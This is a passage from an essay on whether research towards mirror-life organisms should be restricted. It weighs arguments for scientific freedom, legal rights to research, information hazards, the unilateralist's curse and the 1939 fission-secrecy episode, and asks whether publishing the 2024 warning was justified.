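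Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, also defended the freedom to choose experiments. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, describes a 1935 conversation that Polanyi regarded as decisive, in which the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin argued that science exists to serve practical needs and that seeking truth for its own sake was old-fashioned and futile. On this view, the authorities should direct research as they direct the economy. Polanyi spent years opposing plans to direct science in this way, including British ones.

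He later compared scientists to people working together on a huge jigsaw puzzle, each watching what the others have fitted and looking for the next piece. No manager could direct them better, he argued, because nobody knows what the finished picture looks like. He also recalled that in January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme what practical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded that July.

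Polanyi told the story to show that nobody can choose research by predicting its uses. It supports caution almost as well, because the use that he and Russell had missed was a weapon. But he was arguing against planning research, and a single prohibition would leave scientists free to choose among other lines of work. Requiring a committee to approve every step towards a mirror organism would come closer to what he feared, because the committee would have to judge in advance which lines of work were worth following.

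The political argument for scientific freedom is older than Polanyi's. Voters need reliable knowledge to work out what serves their interests, and politicians have an incentive to interfere with research that embarrasses them. In 1792 the French mathematician Condorcet recommended that no public authority have the power to block new truths that conflicted with its policies. Hilligardt and Wilholt, in *Science and Democracy*, conclude that democracies need something like a separation of powers between science and government. They reject the stronger claim that science needs democracy, because researchers have worked alarmingly well under dictators. Their success also counts a little against Polanyi, since it suggests science can achieve a good deal without much freedom.

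### How far each argument reaches

Wilholt (2012), a philosopher at the University of Hannover, examined the limits of three arguments for free research. The argument from individual autonomy is that people need knowledge to form and pursue their own aims, so nobody should stop them from seeking it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte even claimed a human right to investigate every possible object without limit. Wilholt replies that the argument protects individuals who seek knowledge by their own efforts, whereas modern science is a joint enterprise that the public pays for. Public roads also add to everyone's freedom of movement, yet nobody demands a freedom to build roads. Making a mirror organism would probably take many laboratories and a lot of public money, so the autonomy argument would give little support to people who wanted to do it.

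Wilholt calls Polanyi's kind of argument epistemic, meaning that it concerns how people gain knowledge. The argument is that a society learns more if it lets different groups try different things, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Wilholt thinks this supports a free choice of methods better than a free choice of questions, and notes that researchers have made important discoveries on topics that others set for them. The argument is also weaker when the knowledge is less valuable. It is a good defence of using mirror molecules to study how proteins fold, but a weaker defence of making a mirror organism, which even former advocates of the idea think would reveal little they could not learn in other ways.

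The political argument for scientific freedom, in Wilholt's account, is that it protects science from powerful people who want to steer it towards certain results or suppress others. A moratorium on making mirror organisms does neither if the reason for it is physical danger. But a government that paid only for alarming studies of mirror molecules, or suppressed a reassuring one, would be doing what Condorcet warned against. The political argument therefore applies more to the research that might justify or end a moratorium than to the moratorium itself.

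None of the three arguments is absolute, and Wilholt concludes that an appeal to the freedom of research should open a public debate rather than close it. That seems right, and regulators likewise cannot end the debate by pointing out that freedom has limits.

### The legal position

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty that most countries have joined, requires governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interpreted the article in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The committee's comments are influential but do not bind governments (Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, *Innovating in uncharted terrain*).

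For the committee, this freedom includes researchers' ability to define their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad and share their results. It also includes the freedom to question the ethics of a project and to withdraw from it, as Adamala and Glass did.

The committee also accepts that governments may limit research. A limit must have a basis in law and promote the general welfare. If several measures would achieve the same purpose, the government must choose the least restrictive, and the burden of that measure must not outweigh its benefit. A government that limits the content of research bears "a strict burden of justification."

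A halt to creating mirror organisms could probably meet these conditions. The harm it aims to prevent is serious and irreversible, and the burden on researchers is small. Built-in safeguards would be less restrictive, but "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) does not consider them reliable enough. A ban on all mirror molecules would almost certainly fail the conditions, because a much narrower rule could prevent the same harm. Restrictions on enabling research fall in between. A government would have to show that halting only the final step, the creation of the organism, was not enough, much as Daniel Steel's account of precaution would require.

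The strict burden on the state seems to conflict with the 2025 Asilomar anniversary statement, which places the burden on whoever wants to make mirror life. The two can fit together if the government must first show a realistic threat of grave harm and can then reasonably ask the would-be maker for evidence of safety. The committee calls the use of the precautionary principle against research itself "sometimes controversial" and says that people more often use the principle to control what others do with the results. That distinction is less clear for a mirror bacterium, because the result of the research would be the dangerous object.

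Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but the official explanation allows the same limits as the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*. Those include limits necessary for public safety or health. Eurac Research notes that some lawyers think the article matters little in practice because the EU has only modest powers over science.

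National law can matter more. Germany's constitution states flatly that research shall be free, and German courts accept limits on it only to protect other constitutional values, such as life and health. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin counts both a ban on a particular research project and a requirement to get special permission as restrictions that need justifying. So in Germany, a system of gates and permits would have to pass a constitutional test, as a moratorium would, even though it looks gentler.

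### When an experiment is also an act

The traditional case for free inquiry relies on a distinction between acquiring knowledge and acting on the world. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1970s that modern science had largely erased this distinction, because scientists now learn by intervening in what they study, while ancient thinkers could only contemplate the stars. Usually the intervention is on a small model of the real thing, so mistakes stay in the laboratory. Jonas pointed out that some experiments have no such model. The first atomic bomb test was itself an atomic explosion, and altering a living thing for research still alters it. Researchers are then responsible for the experiment as they would be for any other act.

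The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes Jonas's larger project as an ethics for technological powers that earlier moral thinking had never had to consider. Mirror life is close to the cases he had in mind, because researchers could not first make a harmless small version of a self-reproducing organism.

An experiment in containment becomes an act upon the world, in Jonas's sense, only if the organism escapes. Microbiologists already keep lethal pathogens in sealed laboratories, and few people call this an act upon the world. Jonas's argument therefore cannot replace an estimate of how likely an escape is. But it does show why calling the work "research" gives it no special protection, since a company that made a mirror bacterium for profit and a university that made one out of curiosity would expose everybody else to the same danger.

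A publication by the Freie Universität Berlin expresses a milder version of the idea that most scientists already accept, namely that the search for truth is a worthy end but does not justify every means. Rules on human experiments follow from this principle. They limit the methods researchers may use without declaring the question illegitimate, and a halt to making mirror organisms would do the same.

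In philosopher of science Philip Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science", the right research agenda is the one that well-informed people with different outlooks would agree on after hearing one another out. Such a group would probably refuse to make a mirror organism, since everyone would share the danger and few would gain. It might well split over enabling research, because it would include patients who need better drugs. Real discussions fall far short of this ideal. For example, the audience at the workshop organised by David Gillum and others was mostly professionals.

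Kitcher also distinguishes between a duty not to do certain research and a legal ban on it. He thought that scientists sometimes had a duty not to look for inborn differences in ability between social groups, because flawed results could make life worse for people who were already badly off. But he opposed banning the research, partly because its supporters would then claim that the authorities were hiding the truth. This reason is weaker for mirror life, where a ban would not lend support to a harmful belief. His distinction is still useful, because an argument that scientists should not make a mirror organism does not settle whether a state should punish them for it.

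Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable consequences of what they do. They may be to blame if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, which is reckless, or fail to notice one they should have noticed, which is negligent. In her example from nuclear physics, nobody could fairly blame James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron in 1932, for the atomic bomb. But after physicists learned in the winter of 1938–39 that uranium atoms could split, a bomb was foreseeable, and they had a duty to consider it.

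By this standard, nobody can blame the biologists who wanted to build mirror cells in 2019 for failing to predict the arguments of 2024, although the Purdue chemists' 1992 advice makes them slightly less innocent. Anyone who began such a project now could not plead ignorance. The case of chemists who make mirror components is less clear. They can foresee that someone might misuse their work, but many other people would have to make further choices first, and a remote contribution to someone else's wrongdoing is not recklessness.

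Douglas also argues that scientists who want less supervision have a reason to accept more responsibility. If they will not consider the consequences of their work, somebody else has to, and that person would need the power to look into their laboratories and stop them.

### What the critics are defending

Ting Zhu's commentary in Nature in September 2025 is the fullest defence of mirror biology by someone who works in it. Zhu complains that after more than thirty years of discussion about mirror organisms, the conversation turned within a few months to hard limits on basic research and its funding. Zhu argues that it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning (copying genes in the laboratory) long before it gave patients insulin. Zhu adds that if a possibility as distant as mirror life justified moratoria on basic research,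 similar rules would be needed across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

The case for open inquiry does not extend to making a mirror organism. Zhu has joined more than a dozen other researchers in a voluntary effort to define ethical boundaries, whose members commit to preventing the creation of dangerous molecules or organisms. Zhu wants rules that apply to either handedness, because engineered organisms of ordinary handedness may also be dangerous, and mirror molecules may prove toxic or become pollutants through heavy use. Under Zhu's proposal, governments would update the rules as knowledge grew, and there would be a checkpoint long before anyone could make a mirror cell.

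The comparison with electricity is weak. Alternating current has killed many people, but people in a city who regretted installing it could switch it off. Cloning is an odd example for Zhu to use, because biologists paused some of that work in the 1970s and it still produced insulin for patients. The comparisons work better as arguments against a broad restriction on mirror molecules, which would have stopped a useful technology because of what it might lead to.

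Zhu's neutral rule is also harder to apply, because a chemist can tell whether something is a mirror organism much more easily than whether it "could endanger human health or the environment". If the worry is that restrictions will spread to harmless work, a rule against mirror organisms is safer than a rule against everything dangerous.

Ellington told Scientific American that the warning was like banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. He worried less about a mostly unknown threat in the distant future than about losing the good that researchers can do now, and he feared that governments would respond in ways the 2024 authors did not intend.

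The transistor is comparable to the components and methods of mirror biology. It had thousands of uses, and other people chose to commit crimes with it only much later. Banning mirror peptides would be as absurd as banning the transistor would have been. Glass, who is on the other side of the argument, said of such peptides in the same article that he saw "absolutely no reason to prohibit this". A mirror organism is perhaps more like a self-copying computer program that nobody could ever delete, and a ban on releasing such a program would not have delayed the transistor.

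At the workshop that Gillum and others organised, one speaker made a similar comparison with machines that synthesise DNA. According to the University of Kent, the speaker pointed out that these machines had led to the modern debate about mirror life, gene editing and much of biotechnology, and said that stopping them forty years ago for fear of where they might lead would have been a disaster. This is the best of the comparisons because it concerns the kind of research that could enable mirror life, and it shows how much can be lost by restricting a general-purpose tool. It does not show what would be lost by restricting a tool with only one important use, or the mirror organism itself.

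Tangermann's *Scientists Debate Whether to Halt Type of Research* quotes an interview in which Sven Klussmann said that people "should not panic yet" and warned against restricting research "too early". His warning implies that a restriction would be right at some later time, but he did not say what would mark it. He works on drugs made from mirror RNA and probably had that kind of research in mind. The warning is sound for such drugs, since restricting them would be a mistake at any time, but it is hard to follow for a mirror organism because the last moment at which a restriction would still work may be difficult to recognise. The chemist and commentator Derek Lowe, who was also not worried about present research, suggested setting "some tripwires for the future", which at least offers a way to decide when to restrict research.

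A researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain may come closest to defending mirror organisms themselves. The researcher insists on drawing attention to the possible benefits of mirror life, but also calls it a step into the unknown that needs caution, and does not propose creating it.

### Would one ban chill other research?

If the critics are mostly defending work that the 2024 paper would also protect, the remaining question is whether a narrow restriction would stay narrow in practice. A rule can discourage work that it does not forbid, which is known as a chilling effect. Researchers may be unsure whether the rule covers them, or decide that finding out would take too long. Young scientists may choose a different subject.

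The US policy, which bars federal funding for mirror life and six other kinds of research, offers some evidence of how restrictions work in practice. Researchers and universities must identify any work that might produce a seriously harmful agent and assess its risks and benefits before they apply for funds. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease, according to 虎嗅网. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it is so unclear that it could prove too lax or too strict. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody work with no direct connection to pathogens.

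This is good evidence that vague rules about dangerous research can stop work that few people consider dangerous. It is less relevant to the rule on mirror life. The unclear parts of the policy concern how much an experiment might change a pathogen and whether the benefits justify it, which are matters of degree. Whether something is a living organism made of mirror molecules is mostly a matter of fact, and no laboratory is close to making anything that would raise the question.

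The people who apply the rule or write about it could still discourage safe research. Biosafety officers at the Gillum workshop often had to interpret phrases such as containment "appropriate to the level of risk", which offer little help with mirror molecules that fit no existing category. An officer in doubt may find it safer to say no. Cara, writing for general readers, described mirror building blocks and mirror organisms together, then reported that scientists wanted to ban or heavily restrict "such research". A university administrator who read only that might advise a chemist to drop a safe project.

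Critics also fear that one ban would make the next one easier. Alexander Titus, who writes about biotechnology policy, calls this a "shock doctrine". The blog post *Mirror Life* summarises the argument: recombinant DNA, genetically modified organisms and synthetic cells each led people to imagine the worst and call for a ban, and each time the benefits came without the disasters. The pattern is real, but it leaves out dangers that people were right to worry about early on, such as asbestos. It also cannot show how many disasters people prevented by being careful.

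A ban justified by the bare possibility of disaster would set a precedent for halting almost any research. The case against making mirror life relies on a realistic threat, which sets a much narrower precedent, so it matters that officials state that reason when they act. Evans and colleagues would prefer no ban, but they agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. In their slides for the National Academies, they ask for concrete steps to ensure that a rule against creating them does not limit useful research.

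One reply is that scientists also lose freedom when the public stops trusting them. In The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*, Nick Talbot, a plant scientist who took part in the 2024 warning, called it "a clear example of scientists acting responsibly", possibly decades ahead of any danger. The laboratory added that researchers should remain free to work on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness. The researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain has spent years trying to repair the reputation of genetically modified organisms, and wants scientists to learn from past mistakes in explaining such work to the public. If a careless project or a cover-up damaged the reputation of mirror biology in the same way, chemists who make mirror drugs would suffer too.

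The evidence that restraint earns trust is weaker than its supporters suggest. Gillum and colleagues point to Cambridge, Massachusetts, which adopted strict rules on genetic engineering in the 1970s after a public quarrel with its universities. Biogen then built a pilot plant there because the rules were clear and stable, and the city became the leading centre of the biotechnology industry. But Cambridge also had Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which would have attracted companies under many sets of rules. The case shows that firm regulation need not drive research away, but it is not an example of self-restraint, because the city government imposed the rules after residents objected to leaving the decision to scientists.

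Restraint can also backfire. A public that hears leading biologists say their own projects might have destroyed most complex life could reasonably become more suspicious of biology. Giving up something that nobody can yet make is also a small sacrifice for most of the profession, though not for Adamala and Glass. Douglas gives a stronger reason for scientists to act early. At the Gillum workshop, 80 per cent of those polled thought governments should already be considering regulation, and only 6 per cent disagreed. If regulation is coming anyway, chemists who want a rule that distinguishes a mirror peptide from a mirror bacterium have good reason to help write it.

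## Whether some knowledge is not worth its risk

A halt to making mirror organisms would also stop people from learning anything that can be learned only from such organisms. Some supporters of a halt say the world is better off without this knowledge. They could mean that the knowledge would be harmful to hold, whatever anybody did with it, that getting it is dangerous, or that its spread would let other people do harm. The case against mirror life rests mainly on the dangers of getting and spreading the knowledge, and depends very little on the idea that some truths are bad to know.

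### Forbidden knowledge

Stories about people who wanted to know too much go back at least to Prometheus and the Garden of Eden. Roger Shattuck, a US literary scholar who flew over the ruins of Hiroshima as a wartime pilot, followed the theme up to modern physics and genetics in his 1996 book *Forbidden Knowledge*. According to The American Conservative's *What Can I Know?*, one of his six categories of forbidden knowledge is dangerous knowledge, which could lead to catastrophe. But The New York Review of Books quotes his view that what the sciences discover "is not forbidden in and of itself", and that the trouble is that scientists cannot control how people apply it.

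Joanna Kempner, a sociologist at Rutgers University, has studied forbidden knowledge among working scientists. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, found that scholars usually recognise two kinds: knowledge that people could get only by unacceptable means, and knowledge that would give humans powers thought to belong to God. Kempner (2015), in *The production of forbidden knowledge*, described the religious kind more broadly, as knowledge that violates a sacred natural order or might undermine the social order.

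Some of the language about mirror life has a religious tone. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist and scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, said in an interview that some things in science may be "impermissible to know" and that mirror life might be one of them. The argument for a halt does not depend on this reaction, though the reaction is understandable. Suppose a computer simulation could reliably show whether a mirror bacterium would survive in soil, without helping anyone make one. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning would presumably welcome the answer, since they have asked for more research on the risks.

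A dangerous process is a much more familiar reason for leaving something unknown than a dangerous result. Kempner and her co-authors interviewed 41 academic researchers in 2002 and 2003. Thirty-six agreed that a journal should reject a paper if reviewers concluded its data came from unethical methods, but only two agreed that it should reject one whose results would clash with social norms. The sample is small, but these researchers accepted limits on methods far more readily than limits on findings. A rule against making a mirror organism limits a method, so it relies on a principle most of them already held.

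Kempner and colleagues also argue that scientists learn what is off limits largely from stories about past controversies, so the boundaries are vague and differ between specialties. This is a good reason not to call mirror life forbidden knowledge. A chemist is more likely to give up safe work on mirror proteins if the whole subject seems taboo than if a rule bans only the creation of mirror organisms.

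### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can create what he calls a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without the details, because a capable developer may be able to work them out. Discussing something already public can create an attention hazard, because someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and would find it useful to know which ones experts fear most.

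A living mirror organism would create an idea hazard even if its makers never published their methods. Bostrom points out that showing that something is possible, as happened with the nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to repeat it. Funders and governments that now consider a mirror organism distant and doubtful would know that one could be made. Even if a perfectly sealed laboratory prevented any escape, someone with a less secure laboratory could still repeat the work.

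Enabling research creates what Bostrom calls a development hazard, meaning that progress in a field gives people new capabilities that may have bad consequences. Nearly everything useful creates this kind of hazard. Bostrom's examples include medical advances that reduce infant mortality, and he adds that the fact that work creates a hazard does not show that it is bad on balance. Someone who calls a mirror component an information hazard still has to show that the hazard outweighs the component's value.

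### The argument in four premises

The knowledge most likely to be not worth its risk is knowledge of how to make a mirror organism. The argument against acquiring it runs like this:

1. People could not unlearn it.
2. Some of those who had it would misuse it.
3. Defences could not keep up.
4. People could get most of its value in other ways.

The first premise is similar to what J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, said in 1947, that physicists had "known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". In an excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio, Shattuck takes him to mean moral knowledge, but physicists cannot lose the knowledge of how to build a bomb either.

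The usual objection is that if one group refuses to learn something, others will discover it anyway, perhaps with fewer scruples. Silk (2019) similarly warns in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research* that banning a controversial line of research may move it to a country with looser standards, where it could do more harm.

This objection is strong when a discovery is easy and several groups are close to making it. But making a mirror organism would now take an enormous effort, and nobody appears to be trying, so whoever went first would create much of the danger. Bostrom similarly argues that a country far ahead in weapons may lose by rushing to invent the next generation, because its rivals may then get it sooner. Delay also gives people time to prepare. The objection would be much stronger if another country started a serious programme, or if the work became easy enough for many laboratories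 to do.

There is some evidence that people who would misuse research read the scientific literature. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a RAND working paper, describes how Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory, but its plan for a large-scale release came to nothing, so the literature alone was not enough.

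One can also object that hardly anybody would want a weapon that might kill its owners and that nobody could recall. Most attackers want their cause or their people to survive. Still, a few people have wanted to kill indiscriminately, and *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Kevin Esvelt fears somebody could turn mirror organisms into weapons. But the premise does not depend on malice, because a well-meaning company that trusted its safeguards too much could do as much damage as a terrorist. John Glass told Zadeh that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life that was completely safe and contained, and added that "perfect biocontainment is a myth".

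The premise about defence is well supported for the living world as a whole. Vaughn Cooper said that nobody could protect every susceptible species at once, because "you can't bleach the earth". The objection is that defenders need knowledge too, and that ignorance has its own dangers, which Bostrom thinks are often greater than those of knowledge. This objection is right about much of mirror biology, including how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. It is less convincing about the mirror organism itself, because studying one might help defenders protect people and some crops but would also show attackers that the weapon worked.

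Research on defences can be hazardous because, as Bostrom notes, the better defenders identify their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. RAND's working paper proposes a procedure for such cases, partly in response to past disputes such as the one over H5N1 influenza. Researchers would score how likely a finding is to do harm, and how much, on a five-point scale before, during and at the end of a project. An independent group could review difficult cases. Most projects would go ahead as normal, some would be published without sensitive methods or data, and a few would stop.

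RAND's paper lists mirror life among the emerging subjects that need such a framework, but many of its scores would be guesses, since nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe. The procedure would still be useful because it makes researchers consider the question before they have an exciting result, when it is easier to be impartial. The working paper notes that the procedure relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fall short.

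One can object that the value of the research is not replaceable, because nobody can find a substitute for a benefit that nobody has thought of. Edward Teller, who led the US effort to build the hydrogen bomb, thought people should always prefer more knowledge because they cannot foresee its consequences. Kempner and her co-authors also say that nobody can predict what knowledge will lead to before obtaining it, and they mention Galileo and Darwin, whose ideas met resistance and then changed how people saw the world.

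Teller's reasoning is weak, because if nobody can foresee the consequences, nobody has grounds to expect good ones either. Galileo's and Darwin's work threatened people's beliefs, which is a kind of harm that a society can survive. The scientists with the most to gain from finding a unique benefit of mirror organisms have mostly failed to find one. But the premise that there is no unique benefit is false for many mirror components, which may have medical uses that chemists cannot easily get in another way. The argument therefore does not justify treating knowledge of those components as something nobody should have.

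If the argument succeeds, it supports not making the organism. That is safer than making it and keeping the method secret, because secrecy creates problems that don't arise when there is nothing to hide. Bostrom warns that enemies who notice somebody hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having. His example of how suppression backfires is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. Secrecy also gives insiders power, which they can use to hide their mistakes.

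### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten independent groups could each take a step towards a mirror organism, and the step is in fact dangerous. Each group assesses the risk honestly but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the step safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one takes the step is about 65 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. The outcome depends on the most optimistic group, even though nobody in the example is selfish and the groups as a whole are not biased towards optimism.

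One of their historical cases also involves a living thing that multiplied. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, which had virtually none. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of *N* groups estimates the value with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is

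1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single group would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four groups would do so about half the time.

The formula also shows when the curse is weak. If the true value were −3 and the errors were the same size, even ten groups would produce a wrong decision only about 1 per cent of the time, because so large an error is rare. The curse could still matter for mirror organisms, even if they are very dangerous, because its strength depends on how bad the project is compared with the size of the errors. Experts' estimates of the danger range from negligible to the end of most complex life. When honest estimates differ that much, a well-meaning group could easily misjudge even a terrible project.

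The 65 per cent chance that at least one group goes ahead also depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance could fall towards 10 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, demand a more favourable estimate before they act, or defer to a law or a vote. If the ten groups in the example voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly approve the step would be about one in 7,000.

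The paper points out, however, that a vote among those able to take a step may favour the enthusiasts, since people who thought the step a bad idea will have stopped developing the ability to take it. Adamala and Glass gave up the goal of making a mirror cell, so a future vote among laboratories able to make one might leave them out. A vote open to everyone affected would avoid this, but it would be much harder to organise.

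A majority can also be wrong. The synthetic biologists who met in 2019 would have voted for mirror bacteria, and opinion changed only after long discussions with immunologists and ecologists. For mirror life, sharing evidence with other fields therefore seems better than voting within one field.

The curse can also work in reverse, when any one party can block something. Suppose ten governments could each veto ending a moratorium on some mirror component, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. At least one would block a safe component about 65 per cent of the time. A unanimity rule is easier to defend for a mirror organism, where a mistaken refusal would do little damage.

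Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions already deal with most cases. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule that might have side effects, for example, should usually pass it on for testing, because later stages exist to find such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for very unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. A mirror drug would go through the same tests as any other drug, but once a mirror organism had escaped, there would be no later stage at which somebody could stop it.

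*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, makes the more hostile reply that acting alone has mostly done good. It cites Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of a US missile attack as a false alarm. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that a rule of conformity might not have improved history overall, though they suspect people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

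These examples do little to support someone who wants to make a mirror organism. Tubman was opposing people with wicked aims, whereas the curse concerns people who share an aim and disagree about the facts. Petrov avoided starting something irreversible. The essay allows for caution about weapons technology because its harms are widely understood and well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. Neither was true of mirror life before 2024, when few people understood the danger and the scientists who hoped to build a mirror cell meant well.

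### The physicists who tried to keep a secret

Physicists faced a similar problem in January 1939, when news reached the United States that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in New York, realised that if each split released spare neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. He wanted physicists in the United States, Britain and France to discuss any such finding privately. Enrico Fermi, who worked with him, was reluctant. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. People who disagree about mirror life often disagree over the same question.

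Experiments in March 1939 confirmed that the neutrons existed. According to the official US account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Szilard's group then enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, and leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because a letter on the subject had already appeared. He published his results, and the agreement collapsed.

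One refusal was enough, as in the model, but Joliot's reasons do not quite fit it. He apparently saw little point in keeping quiet if others had not, and he does not seem to have concluded that publication was harmless. His refusal was therefore a problem of trust as much as of judgement. An agreement of this kind has to include everyone close to the result before any of them publishes.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, independently noticed the same thing in 1939 and resolved to tell nobody. That resolve lasted only until war broke out, when he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors credit those conversations with starting Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the US-led project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

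The attempt at secrecy partly succeeded. Physicists' censorship of their own work became fairly complete more than a year after the first attempt, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*. By then Fermi had measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, which helps determine whether it can be used in a reactor, and Szilard had pressed him to withhold the figure. The German physicist Walther Bothe later got a figure more than twice as high, probably because his graphite was impure, and concluded that graphite would not work. Fermi's figure would have exposed the mistake. It is hard to say how much the mistake slowed the German project, which had other difficulties.

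Secrecy therefore failed for a basic discovery that several laboratories could make within weeks, and worked better for a later measurement, when war had given everyone a reason to cooperate. Restraint is easier for mirror life in one respect. The physicists already had their results and were arguing about whether to announce them, whereas nobody has made a mirror organism, so there is no such result to leak. But Szilard was dealing with a fairly small community in a few countries, while many more biologists in many more places could now contribute to mirror life. An agreement among the best-known laboratories would leave most of them out.

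### Was it right to publish the warning?

The scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024 faced the same kind of choice as Szilard, and they chose to publish. They were free to do so, but a 299-page report on a danger that few people had considered could have done harm as well as good. Bostrom writes that discussing an idea can do further harm even when it is already public. Mirror organisms had been in the scientific literature since at least 1992, so the warning created little new idea hazard. But it may have created an attention hazard, because anyone looking for a catastrophic weapon could learn from it that dozens of distinguished scientists feared this one.

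The authors gave two main reasons for publishing. They thought that if nobody raised serious concerns, ordinary well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life eventually. They also wanted other scientists to look for errors. Sebastian Oehm, one of the authors, told Zadeh that finding one "would have been great for the world". Private consultation alone would have been a worse way to find errors, because sceptics the group did not know would never have seen the argument.

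The unilateralist's curse clarifies the trade-off in publishing a warning, which should lower each group's chance of wrongly judging the work safe but may also increase the number of interested groups. Suppose ten groups each have a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, and a warning halves that chance but attracts ten more groups. The chance that at least one group goes ahead would be about 64 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without the warning. If the warning instead cut each group's chance of a mistake to 1 per cent, the figure for twenty groups would be about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that publication is justified if it reduces each group's chance of a mistake by a much larger factor than it increases the number of groups.

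So far it seems to have done so. Funders have begun to rule out such projects, and no laboratory appears to have started one since. The wider public has hardly noticed. Zadeh reports that the story appeared in the New York Times and the Guardian and then faded. In October 2025, the organisers of a session on mirror life at a large synthetic biology event in Paris polled the audience and found that most people had heard the term only briefly or not at all. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, a RAND paper published in July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues also found that awareness was limited outside specialist circles. These findings are reassuring about the attention hazard, but we can't tell much from them about whether anyone with bad intentions was among the few who noticed.

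The Purdue chemists' quieter warning in 1992 did not stop public funders from paying for work towards a mirror cell in 2019. If the 2024 group had warned only the laboratories it knew, others could have started the same work later without hearing any objection.

The group first asked many experts to refute the argument. A few weeks before publication, Glass explained it under embargo to the security committee of a US consortium of synthetic biologists. This was a reasonable way to handle a possible information hazard, because somebody would probably have found any obvious mistake before the idea spread. It also followed the principle of conformity fairly well, though the people who made the final decision were naturally those the argument had persuaded.

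It is harder to judge whether the long report should have been published alongside the short article. Most policymakers needed only the conclusion and the main reasons for it, but without the detail, outside experts would have had to trust the authors. David Perrin, for one, found the report more reasoned than the article. Reviewers most need the evidence about how ordinary organisms would respond to a mirror bacterium. They need much less about how anyone might make one, so researchers writing later papers should be most willing to omit that.

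A mistaken warning about mirror life could do another kind of harm by making people slower to respond to a more immediate threat. Alexander Titus told Zadeh that biosecurity was "starting to become the boy who cried wolf". This risk is a good reason to state the uncertainties plainly, but it would not have justified silence, since the danger could be real and the authors were asking people to give up very little.

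Parker and colleagues now want governments to lead in communicating these risks, by being open about what is known, using analogies carefully and anticipating misperceptions. The attention hazard will grow if this communication reaches many more people. A short public message that nobody should make a mirror organism adds little to the hazard, because that advice has been public since 2024. A paper comparing the ways a mirror organism could do the most damage would add a lot, and most of the people deciding on a restriction could do so without it.

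## Which research a restriction should cover

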